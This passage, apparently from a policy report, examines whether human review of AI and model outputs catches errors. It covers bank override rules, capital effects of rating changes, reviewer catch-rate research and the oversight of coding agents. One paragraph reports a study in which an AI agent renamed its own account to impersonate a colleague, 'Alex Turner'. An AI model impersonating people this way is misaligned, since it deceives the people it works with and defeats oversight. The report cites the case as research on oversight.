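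This framework could give human review the credit that SR 26-2 does not. According to the OCC, a bank may classify the risk of an AI use by its potential consequences, by how much agency the bank transfers to the system, and by "the degree of human oversight". Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced one that only helps staff draft internal documents.

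The OCC distinguishes between people who approve an output before the bank uses it and people who monitor a system and can step in. Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC's framework, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists consequences, autonomy, reversibility and the volume of work among the factors that may determine how closely people should be involved. Volume matters because an officer who can open the files for 20 loan recommendations a day mostly can't do so for 600.

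Letting human oversight lower a model's risk class could create a circular argument. The OCC suggests that uses with serious consequences may warrant stronger controls, including more direct human oversight and more independent validation. Suppose a bank puts a lending assistant in a lower class because an officer approves every output, and therefore validates it less rigorously. More of the assistant's errors may then reach the officer, and the lower class depended on the officer's ability to catch them. Medical software makers can run into the same problem when a radiologist's review lowers a program's safety class.

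The wording also allows another reading. An examiner could treat the degree of oversight as a description of how the bank uses the system and still ask for evidence that the oversight works. The framework has components on testing and performance monitoring. According to Morrison Foerster, monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. A bank could use either component to measure how many bad recommendations its officers approve, but the framework does not set enforceable requirements, so it doesn't have to.

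The OCC prepared the document with the help of AI and states in a footnote that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. This reassures readers about who is responsible for the text, but they would need the draft to know how many errors the review removed.

Some financial regulators have become more sceptical of human review as a safeguard. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider retaining overall accountability more important than human review. Accountability gives senior managers a reason to find out whether review works, but it does not by itself make officers better at spotting bad loans.

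### How the older US guidance treated overrides

SR 26-2 never uses the word "override". Two of the documents the agencies withdrew in April treated overrides as something to monitor, though for different reasons.

The first was a bulletin on credit scoring from the OCC (1997), which told bank management to review tracking reports on scoring models, "including the performance of overrides". In the preceding months, examiners had found several kinds of misuse, including inconsistent use of models, with excessive overrides. The OCC added in its press release that such overrides can undermine the integrity of a scoring model.

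Part of the concern was fairness. American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models* quotes a warning that lenders who override too often may not apply the same criteria to every applicant. The speaker accepted that a bank might use overrides to expand one type of lending, as long as it did so fairly. For example, a bank's officers might approve 8% of the men who score below the cut-off but only 4% of the women. Each approval could look reasonable by itself, so the bank would need the full log to notice the difference.

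Lenders wanted to know how many overrides were too many. An undated answer on the trade site BankersOnline repeated "word on the street" that OCC examiners looked more closely at a lender once it overrode more than 10% of scores. The site warned readers not to treat this as a safe rule, because it was not in the examination procedures.

SR 11-7, from 2011, instead treated overrides as a sign that the model had limitations or was not performing as intended, and it made analyzing them part of ongoing monitoring. Banks were to examine why staff overrode the model and how those cases turned out. If the override rate was high, or if overrides consistently improved on the model's results, the model probably needed revision.

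| Guidance | Period | Treatment of overrides |
|---|---|---|
| OCC Bulletin 1997-24 | May 1997 to April 2026 | Review how they perform, and avoid excessive use |
| SR 11-7 | April 2011 to April 2026 | Analyze reasons and results, since many overrides may mean a weak model |
| SR 26-2 | Since April 2026 | No mention |

In 1997 the OCC mainly suspected the officers, whereas the agencies in 2011 were more suspicious of the model. Either suspicion can be right, so a bank needs to know how the loans turned out.

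Banks can still track overrides even though the new text no longer covers them, and large lenders have good commercial reasons to continue. Other passages in the new text could partly serve the same purpose. The agencies mention overlays and adjustments as a response when a model stops performing as expected. An overlay usually changes many outputs at once, such as by raising the predicted risk of every hotel during a pandemic, whereas an override changes one borrower's result. A bank that monitors only overlays would miss the loan officer's part in its decisions.

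The omission is understandable because the guidance covers every kind of bank model, including many whose outputs nobody reviews one by one. But the old passages were among the few official requests anywhere for organizations to check how human corrections turned out, and the agencies removed them just as more staff began to work with AI recommendations.

### How a changed rating alters required capital

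Overrides have a more direct legal effect in bank capital rules. Capital is the part of a bank's funding, mostly shareholders' money, that absorbs losses. Under the international Basel standards, a bank with its regulator's permission can use its own models to help calculate how much capital it needs. These models estimate each borrower's probability of default (PD), the chance that the borrower will default within a year. The bank needs more capital when the PD is higher.

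For a loan to a company, the basic formula gives the required capital as a share of the loan:

*K* = *LGD* × [*N*((*G*(*PD*) + √*R* × *G*(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − *R*)) − *PD*] × *M*

*LGD*, or loss given default, is the share of the loan the bank loses if the borrower defaults. *N* is the cumulative normal distribution and *G* is its inverse. *R* measures how strongly borrowers tend to default together, and *M* adjusts for the length of the loan. The term that begins with *N* estimates the default rate in a year so bad that it should occur only once in 1,000. The formula then subtracts the ordinary default rate, because banks are supposed to cover expected losses separately.

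Take a company with a PD of 2%, a loss given default of 40% and a loan with an effective maturity of two and a half years. The formula puts the default rate for such companies in the very bad year at about 19%. Subtracting the ordinary 2% leaves 17%. Multiplying by 40%, and by 1.20 for the length of the loan, gives a capital requirement of 8.2%. For a loan of €10 million, different ratings lead to these amounts:

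| Probability of default | Expected loss per year | Required capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | €20,000 | €495,000 |
| 1% | €40,000 | €656,000 |
| 2% | €80,000 | €817,000 |
| 5% | €200,000 | €1,066,000 |

Now suppose the model gives the company a PD of 2%, and a credit officer who knows the business lowers it to 1%. The required capital falls by about €160,000, or 20%. The rules are directly crediting human judgement here, because the officer's decision reduces the capital the bank must hold by law. The saving can be smaller, since other rules limit how far a bank's own models can reduce its total capital requirement.

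If the officer was right, the bank was holding more capital than the loan needed. If the model was right, the bank now has too little for that loan, and the shortfall will not show until the company and others like it get into financial trouble. An unjustified change in the opposite direction, from 1% to 2%, makes the bank hold about 24% too much capital. This costs the bank money and may raise the borrower's interest rate, but it does not endanger depositors.

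Loan officers may also find it easier to argue for upgrades. A better rating can make a loan cheaper and help close the deal, so an officer with sales targets has a reason to view a company favorably. Most upgrades may still be justified, but a regulator cannot treat every override as a disinterested second opinion.

### European rules on recording overrides

The Basel standards and the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation allow overrides with conditions. Article 174 of the regulation requires banks to complement statistical rating models with human judgement and oversight. Reviewers are supposed to look for errors caused by the model's weaknesses and consider relevant information the model doesn't use. This assignment is more precise than the one Article 14 of the AI Act gives overseers, because it directs reviewers to areas where they are likely to have knowledge that the model lacks.

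Article 172 requires a bank to document when staff may override a final rating or an input to it, and who is responsible for approving the change. The bank must then analyze how the overridden loans perform, including results broken down by the person responsible.

Article 172 requires a bank to look at what happened after an officer intervened, whereas the AI Act does not require deployers to find out whether their staff's corrections were right. The AI Act classes credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use, so some lenders may have to follow both sets of rules for the same model.

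The European Banking Authority went further in its 2017 guidelines on rating models and asked banks to set a maximum acceptable override rate for each model. It also asked them to compare the model's performance before and after overrides, and to limit how far staff could lower a risk estimate but not how far they could raise it. This fits the capital example, in which unjustified upgrades, but not unjustified downgrades, leave the bank short of capital.

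The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority takes a broader approach to model risk in SS1/23, as issued in 2023. It groups overrides with overlays and other adjustments that banks make after a model produces its output, and expects banks to justify and document them. Under this approach, an override may correct a weak model, but it is also a source of risk that needs control.

These rules give human judgement a good deal of influence and call for evidence of how it turned out. An analysis of overridden loans can show whether the officers' interventions were sound. The main gap in the rules is that this analysis doesn't show how many bad ratings the officers left alone, so it doesn't give a catch rate.

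### What a high or low override rate can mean

A bank's override rate combines corrections with mistakes. In the notation used earlier, it equals *pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*, where *p* is the share of wrong outputs, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate. The next table applies this to 10,000 decisions in four imaginary banks, as if each decision had a known right answer:

| Model and reviewers | *p* | *c* | *f* | Overrides | Errors before review | Errors after review |
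|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor model, useful reviewers | 30% | 60% | 5% | 2,150 | 3,000 | 1,550 |
| Good model, meddling reviewers | 5% | 40% | 20% | 2,100 | 500 | 2,200 |
| Excellent model, careful reviewers | 1% | 80% | 0.2% | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Mediocre model, passive reviewers | 10% | 8% | 0.2% | 98 | 1,000 | 938 |

The first two banks override about 21% of outputs, but one halves its errors and the other more than quadruples them. The last two override about 1%. One corrects most of its few errors, and the other leaves more than 900 uncorrected.

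A 10% limit, like the one lenders believed OCC examiners used, would flag the first two banks and pass the others. That is useful as a prompt to investigate, since a rate of 21% means something is wrong with either the model or the staff. But it is a poor test of whether review works, because it would easily pass the bank with passive reviewers while requiring an explanation from the bank whose officers were correcting a poor model's decisions.

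A limit on overrides can also make the override rate a less reliable measure of the model. If managers tell officers to keep overrides below 10%, the officers may stop correcting the model's errors once they get near the limit. The override rate then looks better even though the model has not improved.

Banks have started to worry about override rates that are too low. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) describes bank leaders' concern that inattentive workers will miss the mistakes of AI models that are right most of the time. A falling override rate could mean that reviewers have become less attentive or that the model has improved. To tell the two apart, a bank could track the override rate on outputs that later proved wrong. If officers used to override 50% of those and now override 20%, they have become more passive, whether or not the model has improved. Where a lender almost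 always follows an outside agency's score, the SCHUFA judgment adds a legal reason to investigate the low override rate.

The reasons officers give for overrides can also help the bank improve the model. If 60 of 100 overrides cite the loss of a major customer, the model is probably missing an input, which the bank can add. Vague entries such as "management judgement" don't help the bank identify what is missing.

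### Do overrides improve predictions of default?

Testing an override is harder than checking a diagnosis, because a rating reflects an estimated probability of default (PD). If a company with a PD of 1% defaults, the rating may still have been right. A bank can judge ratings only in groups, by comparing the defaults it predicted with those that occurred.

Default counts in small groups are weak evidence of whether overrides were right. If officers lower the PD of 100 companies from 2% to 1%, their ratings imply one default in the following year, and the model's imply two. The chance of no defaults is 37% if the officers are right and 13% if the model is right, so a year without defaults favours the officers only slightly.

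With 1,000 such companies, the two predictions would be 10 and 20 defaults. A bank that sided with the officers whenever it saw fewer than 15 would draw the wrong conclusion about one time in ten, whichever side was right. At 100 overrides a year, it would need ten years to reach 1,000 companies. Even this is optimistic, because companies tend to default together in recessions, and a decade may contain only one recession.

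The breakdown by person in Article 172 has the same problem much sooner. An officer who overrides 10 ratings a year may not see enough defaults in an entire career for a fair assessment. The breakdown is better at exposing crude patterns, such as an officer who uses overrides only to upgrade clients in their own sales portfolio.

Comparing the whole portfolio before and after overrides uses more of the data. A bank can calculate the AUC twice, once with the model's ratings and once with the final ones. The AUC is the probability that a borrower who defaulted had a worse rating than one who did not. If it rises from 0.75 to 0.78, the officers' overrides improved the bank's ranking of borrowers.

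The AUC depends only on how the ratings order borrowers. If officers halved every borrower's PD, the AUC would stay the same, but the bank would need much less capital. The bank therefore also has to check whether the final ratings predict the right number of defaults.

Overrides of decisions to grant or refuse a loan are also hard to evaluate, because the bank sees repayment only on the loans it makes. Suppose officers approve 50 applicants whose scores were too low and refuse 50 whose scores were good enough. The bank will learn how many of the first 50 repay but not how many of the second 50 would have, so its default figures won't show whether officers turned away good customers. Overrides of ratings are easier to study if the bank lends to the company either way.

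Even then, an override can change the outcome it was meant to predict. If an officer marks a company as riskier, the bank may lend it less, ask for more collateral or watch it more closely. The company may survive as a result, which will make the override look like a mistake. Similarly, cheaper credit after an upgrade can make the upgrade look wiser than it was. The same complication arose with the US probation officers.

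Those officers' overrides made predictions of new arrests less accurate, which is a reason not to assume that loan officers' overrides improve predictions of default. Loan officers could do better, though, because they may have met the borrower several times, can ask for up-to-date accounts and get some feedback when a loan fails. The European Commission's experiment with hiring and lending decisions is closer to banking, but it did not measure repayment.

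An override log can also miss much of the human influence on a rating. An officer who wants a better result can enter a more generous estimate of the company's future sales and let the model produce the rating. The log then shows a model output that nobody changed. American Banker's account of the 1997 bulletin raises a similar fairness problem, where staff help one applicant improve their qualifications before entering the data but do not help others. To catch this, a bank has to save each version of the inputs, with the name of the person who changed them, and compare the first version with the last.

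## What makes reviewers catch more or fewer errors

A bank that measured how many bad ratings its loan officers catch could not assume the same rate for another model or another team. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment in which people from the same pool used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI system that was equally accurate at each. Two of the tasks had opposite results:

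| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

Adding people raised the AI's error rate on the hotel review task from 27% to 31%, a risk reduction factor of about 0.9. On the bird task, it cut the error rate from 27% to 10%, a factor of about 2.7.

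Catch rates also vary with the kind of error. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), people found 69% of slips in carrying out a plan but only 48% of mistakes in the reasoning behind it. If a new version of an AI system makes fewer slips but the same number of reasoning mistakes, reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of its errors, even if they work as before.

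### Whether the person or the AI is better alone

The hotel and bird results fit a wider pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were more accurate than the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

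A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues studied. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own answer. This is plausible, but the experiments differed in many other ways that could have contributed to the results.

The average was not stable over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated their analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely new studies, and again found a loss (*AutoAnalysis*, 2026). People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, and AI agents selected the studies and extracted the data, with small human audits. Still,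 the earlier result has held up well despite the change in technology.

A medical regulator who compares doctors with and without software will therefore usually see an improvement. A company deciding whether to add a reviewer to a system that could run alone needs to compare the system with and without the reviewer, and on average the system performs worse with one.

### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, even though they knew the proportion in advance. As cancerous cells became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose.

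A majority vote among seven students missed even more cancerous cells than the average student did, because a vote reinforces whichever answer most people give.

The students looked for diseased cells and a reviewer looks for an AI system's errors, but both can get used to answering that nothing is wrong. In two of the clinical experiments described earlier, about half of the cases contained planted errors, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors from a system that errs once in 100 cases. Even the 10% rate the students saw is much higher than that.

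### Time and workload

Reviewers catch fewer errors when they are rushed or when a review runs too long. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports this effect in people inspecting software alone, who otherwise typically found 40% to 60% of the errors.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to check code from an AI system. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The extra time probably helped them find defects, but repairing a defect also takes time, so the experiment doesn't show how much a longer deadline would raise the catch rate.

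A reviewer who checks little may be making a reasonable choice. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), checking every line of a draft takes 27 minutes, and an error that gets through wastes 10 hours. Full checking saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error (27 ÷ 600 minutes). If the AI improves and only 1% of drafts contain one, the reviewer would spend 45 hours to prevent one 10-hour loss. The calculation is very different if an error could kill someone, but an employer who sets the reviewer's pace by the time lost to ordinary mistakes may never account for that risk.

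AI can also increase the number of cases. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because applicants use AI in development. Even if better screening halves its error rate, the agency will make 50% more harmful approvals. If the number of reviewers stays the same, each application gets a third as much review time.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

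A wrong AI suggestion can lead people to make errors they would otherwise have avoided. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and paid online participants made decisions about tutoring. On questions the AI got wrong, those who saw its suggestions made more errors than a control group who saw none. Tutors who saw only the AI's label were wrong on 66% of these questions, and the online participants on 75.5%.

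Asking reviewers to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's seems to make them less responsive to both good and bad advice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts compared their own ratings of teaching videos with an AI system's. They disagreed with 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in its output and with 10% of its correct output. But they revised only 17% of their own ratings when the AI was right and 21% when it was wrong. The people Berger and colleagues studied resisted correct advice in much the same way.

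Reviewers who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice can still be misled by it. The physicians who used CORA, the dermatology system, answered first and still sometimes gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Answering first also requires the reviewer to do the whole task, so the AI saves little or no time.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested people answering questions both without seeing the AI's answers and after seeing them. More than 420 people answered without help, and a rule chose between their answer and the AI's based on how confident each was. The chosen answers were correct 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. On questions where the AI was least confident, other participants saw the AI's two most likely answers before responding. They got 38.3% right, compared with 28.4% for people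 without help and 37.7% for the AI.

Most of that improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. When the AI was wrong, seeing its answers made no statistically significant difference. This is somewhat reassuring about showing the AI's answer first, at least when it comes with an alternative, but it doesn't show that people became good at catching errors.

### Knowledge the AI lacks

Keeping the reviewer's judgement independent helps only if the reviewer has knowledge the AI lacks. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the AI, GPT-5-mini, got about 31% of questions wrong. People answered fewer than a third of those correctly, or 8.9% of all questions. The rule for combining answers recovered very few of these correct answers, because the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right. People would probably have less to add to today's best models on questions of this kind.

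Reviewers are more likely to catch errors when they can see facts missing from the AI's input, such as a patient's appearance or a restaurant's lost lease. Suppose 250 of an AI system's 500 errors come from missing facts. A reviewer might catch 90% of those and 20% of the rest, for a catch rate of 55%. If the developer then gives the system the missing facts, those 250 errors disappear and the catch rate drops to 20%. The number of errors the reviewer misses falls only from 225 to 200, because the upgrade mostly removes errors the reviewer was already catching.

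### Explanations

Explanations could help a reviewer notice something the AI has overlooked, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that they had no significant effect in their first meta-analysis. In the new one, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone, though not necessarily because they helped people catch errors. If the AI is usually right, anything that persuades people to follow it more often will improve their average score.

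In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) separated persuasion from error detection. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photos with technical specifications. Some participants could see whether the photos and specifications pointed to the same conclusion. The researchers chose the cases so that the advice was right 75% of the time both when the two agreed and when they didn't.

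Participants who saw that the two agreed followed the advice more often, even when it was wrong. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. Written explanations improved accuracy, but they also did so by making people follow the advice more. The image-based explanations that Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians did not clearly protect them from a biased model.

Explanations may work better if reviewers can check them against something other than the AI's own account. The CORA results suggest that even this check is unreliable when a source looks relevant but doesn't settle the question.

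### Loss of skill

Reviewers need enough skill at the task to recognize a mistake. In the programming experiment, beginners fixed 16.7% of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact rates are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that it is a poor substitute for programming experience.

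If people write less code because AI writes it for them, they may lose the skill they need to check it. One participant in interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues described their coding skills as "getting rusty". *The Institutional Window* (2026) offers a simple model of this process, in which people learn from working on cases where the AI fails and lose skill on cases they leave to it. The share of cases they must work on themselves to keep their skill is

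*h* = *γ* ÷ (*φπ* + *γ*)

Here *π* is the AI's failure rate, *φ* is how much skill a person gains from each failure, and *γ* is how much they lose from each case left to the AI. Suppose a person gains ten times as much skill from one failure as they lose from one delegated case. They must then work on half of the cases themselves if the AI fails 10% of the time, and on 91% if it fails 1% of the time.

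The direction of this result is more believable than the numbers, because nobody has measured these rates well enough to set a staffing rule. The model also assumes that people learn less from checking a correct output than from diagnosing a failure. If they learned just as much from both, a better AI would not increase the practice they need. But a hospital can't use AI to reduce its radiologists' workload and also have them read most scans without it.

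### When the AI gets better

A more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs for reviewers to spoil. The table uses the earlier error formula for 10,000 decisions and keeps the catch rate at 40% and the false override rate at 2%:

| AI error rate | AI errors | Errors reviewers miss | Errors reviewers add | Errors after review | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
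| 10% | 1,000 | 600 | 180 | 780 | 1.28 |
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 190 | 490 | 1.02 |
| 2% | 200 | 120 | 196 | 316 | 0.63 |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 198 | 258 | 0.39 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 6 | 200 | 206 | 0.05 |

When the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the error rate after review falls only threefold. At 1%, the reviewers more than double the number of errors. The organization would make fewer errors without them, though review could still reduce overall harm if the errors they catch are much more harmful than the ones they add.

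Real reviewers would probably adjust as errors became rare. The blood cell experiments suggest they would raise fewer false alarms but miss a larger share of the errors. Suppose the catch rate fell to 20% and the false override rate to 0.1%. If a system made 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, reviewers would catch 20 of them and introduce about 10 new ones, leaving about 90.

Keeping reviewers alert may cost employers more as AI becomes more accurate. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 40% of errors and a careless one catches none. If the AI's error rate is 5%, careful review improves final accuracy by two percentage points, ignoring cases where the reviewer overrides a correct decision. At 0.5%, it improves accuracy by only 0.2 points, so a bonus based on accuracy would have to be ten times as large per point to reward the same effort. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves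 more generally that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI's errors disappear. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) credits Bastani and Cachon with showing in 2025 that stronger AI can make vigilance harder to reward.

### Reviewing AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task through many actions, such as editing files, running programs and sending messages. Its reviewer may have to approve individual actions, a plan or the finished work. Even a low false override rate becomes a nuisance when the reviewer approves every action. A reviewer who wrongly blocks 2% of correct actions has a 33% chance of interrupting a flawless run of 20 actions at least once.

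Reviewers who approve actions one by one can also miss errors that are visible only in context. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for a reply until the run ended. A reviewer who saw only the message might well have approved it.

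Wang and colleagues also had an AI model trace the causes of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In half of them, the original error occurred within roughly the first fifth of the run. In 72%, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. The model classified the error as reachable by human review in 33% of the runs. No people took part in the runs, so the 33% is an estimate of how often a reviewer would have had a chance to intervene. A reviewer with that chance could still miss the error.

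*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise agents as they work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used software agents professionally, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. These developers set limits on agents beforehand, planned tasks with them and reviewed the results, but rarely watched them as they worked.

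Many of the developers interviewed took shortcuts when reviewing results. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries, or trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer read and approved every line. The interviews can't show how many errors each approach missed. Most of the developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, for which skimming may often have been enough.

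Dissanayake and colleagues measured what happens when passing tests are misleading. Their 36 participants each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the supplied checks, and in two it passed the checks but had a hidden defect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 recorded tasks (39%). After 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. An employer therefore couldn't identify the reviews that missed the defect by asking reviewers how sure they were.

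Participants did at least one further check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but those checks produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35 tasks. Participants recognized the problem in 30 of these and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

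The catch rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the average of 39% is a poor guide to any particular program. A recent visible failure may also have made people more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the effect could be much smaller than it looks.

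Better displays have so far improved reviewers' speed more than their accuracy. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than with the old display. The test was too small to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy, but the added confidence is a reason to test such displays before relying on them.

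### Review that worked

Feedback on their own mistakes may have helped the programmers catch more defects. After three tasks, they saw how their solutions had performed, and their catch rate then rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before but were better at recognizing defects. Some of the improvement could have come from practice, or from wariness, since they now had reason to suspect a trap.

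A field experiment by Epping and colleagues provides the best evidence that good design can overcome the problem of rare targets. On a medical labelling app, 290 people classified blood cells, 20% of which were cancerous. A third of the images had known answers, which the app revealed after each response. Participants competed for prizes based on their performance on those images.

With yes-or-no answers, majority votes of nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Another group estimated the probability that each cell was cancerous. The researchers used the images with known answers to correct each person's tendency to guess too high or too low, then averaged nine people's estimates and corrected the average in the same way. This cut misses to about 9%, with false alarms on about 3% of the other cells. In 1,000 images, 200 of them of cancerous cells, this method would miss about 18 cancerous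 cells instead of 56 and raise about 24 false alarms.

The correction worked only at the group level. Correcting individuals' estimates alone raised their miss rate to nearly 60%. Showing people equal numbers of cancerous and non-cancerous cells in the feedback images also reduced misses but increased false alarms.

A catch rate of 91% slightly exceeds the 90% that safety engineers credit to a plant operator. It required nine people per image, a steady supply of known answers and a target that appeared in one of every five images. Few organizations could afford nine reviewers for every AI output, but some could use them for the small share of decisions where a missed error would do the most harm.

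## What evidence would justify the credit

The correct answers for the images in the blood cell app were known, so the researchers could calculate how many cancerous cells people missed. Organizations that rely on human review seldom know how many of the outputs their reviewers approve are wrong. They could estimate this by seeding a reviewer's work with outputs known to be wrong and counting how many the reviewer catches. Airports and breast-screening programs already test their staff in similar ways.

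### Proposals for testing reviewers

Green, the critic of oversight rules, also proposed how government agencies should show that oversight works. An agency would first run laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and can reveal where people go wrong, and then test the kind of staff who would use the algorithm. It could adopt the algorithm only if the results suggested that decisions would improve and that staff could do the oversight expected of them. It would also have to publish its case and get approval through a democratic process. One of Green's models for this approval is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

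Until an agency produced this evidence, Green would presume that the oversight doesn't work. None of the policies in Green's survey required such tests. The presumption is reasonable because, although reviewers in the experiments described earlier caught some errors, in several cases the AI would have made fewer errors alone. Green would ban police facial recognition even if tests showed that people oversaw it well.

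*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* compares checklists with experiments. With a checklist, an auditor can quickly confirm that a system has a stop button and that its overseers have been trained. An experiment takes longer because researchers have to record whether overseers notice and correct wrong outputs while working with the system. The paper suggests using an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. That would save money, but a company could easily pass the checklist with reviewers who catch almost nothing. If a rule grants credit for review, the checklist is better used to decide whether a company is ready for the experiment.

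*Keeping an Eye on AI* judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which helps define what a test should measure. It also provides a template for recording who monitors a system and what they can do about a problem. When the researchers applied the template to hiring, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. But the template documents oversight without measuring it, and the paper lists evaluation as an unsolved problem.

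The psychology of signal detection offers a way to score reviewers. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs. The usual measure of how well someone tells two things apart is

*d′* = *G*(*c*) − *G*(*f*)

where *G* is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, as in the bank capital formula. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors and wrongly changes 20% of correct outputs scores 1.68. Another who catches 40% and wrongly changes 2% scores 1.80, so the two are about equally good at telling right from wrong outputs, but the second needs more convincing before stepping in. If the AI errs 5% of the time, 10,000 decisions would end with 2,000 errors under the first reviewer and 490 under the second. A test that contained only wrong outputs would favour the first.

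Two data protection authorities have suggested tests of this general kind. The UK Information Commissioner's Office lists "mystery shopping" in *Human review*, part of its guidance on AI audits. These exercises give reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends "awareness checkpoints", which can include simulated anomalies, and gives airport screening as an example. It also describes the researcher Johann Laux's proposal that institutions share the results of tests of their human oversight. Neither authority makes such tests compulsory or sets a minimum catch rate.

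### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Bombs and guns rarely appear in passengers' bags, so airport screeners get little practice in finding them, and managers can't tell from ordinary work how many screeners would miss. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener detects it, and gives the screener feedback.

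The main measure is the hit rate, the share of projected threats that screeners detect. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports a hit rate of 88% at one European airport. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must take remedial training and pass a test on X-ray images before returning to work.

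Airports encounter too few real threats to check directly whether screeners' hit rate on projected threats predicts how many real ones they would find. The answer depends partly on whether the projected threats look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images. About 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag.

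Suppose the screeners detected every unrealistic image because it looked odd. They would then have needed to detect about 82% of the realistic ones to reach 88% overall. Leaving out false alarms, the risk reduction factor would be 5.5 instead of 8.3. Unrealistic images could therefore make the screeners look noticeably better than they are, but the hit rate would still be informative.

The hit rate also leaves out false alarms, so a screener who stopped every bag would score 100%. An airport can tolerate this to some extent, because a needless search usually delays a passenger by a few minutes. But a lender that scored its loan officers this way would encourage them to reject good recommendations.

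Threat projection may also improve the performance it measures, because screeners see threats more often and find out how they did. An airport that stopped projecting threats could not assume its hit rate would stay at 88%. Similarly, a hospital that seeded errors for a month and then stopped would have weaker grounds for claiming the same catch rate a year later.

### Test sets for breast-screening readers

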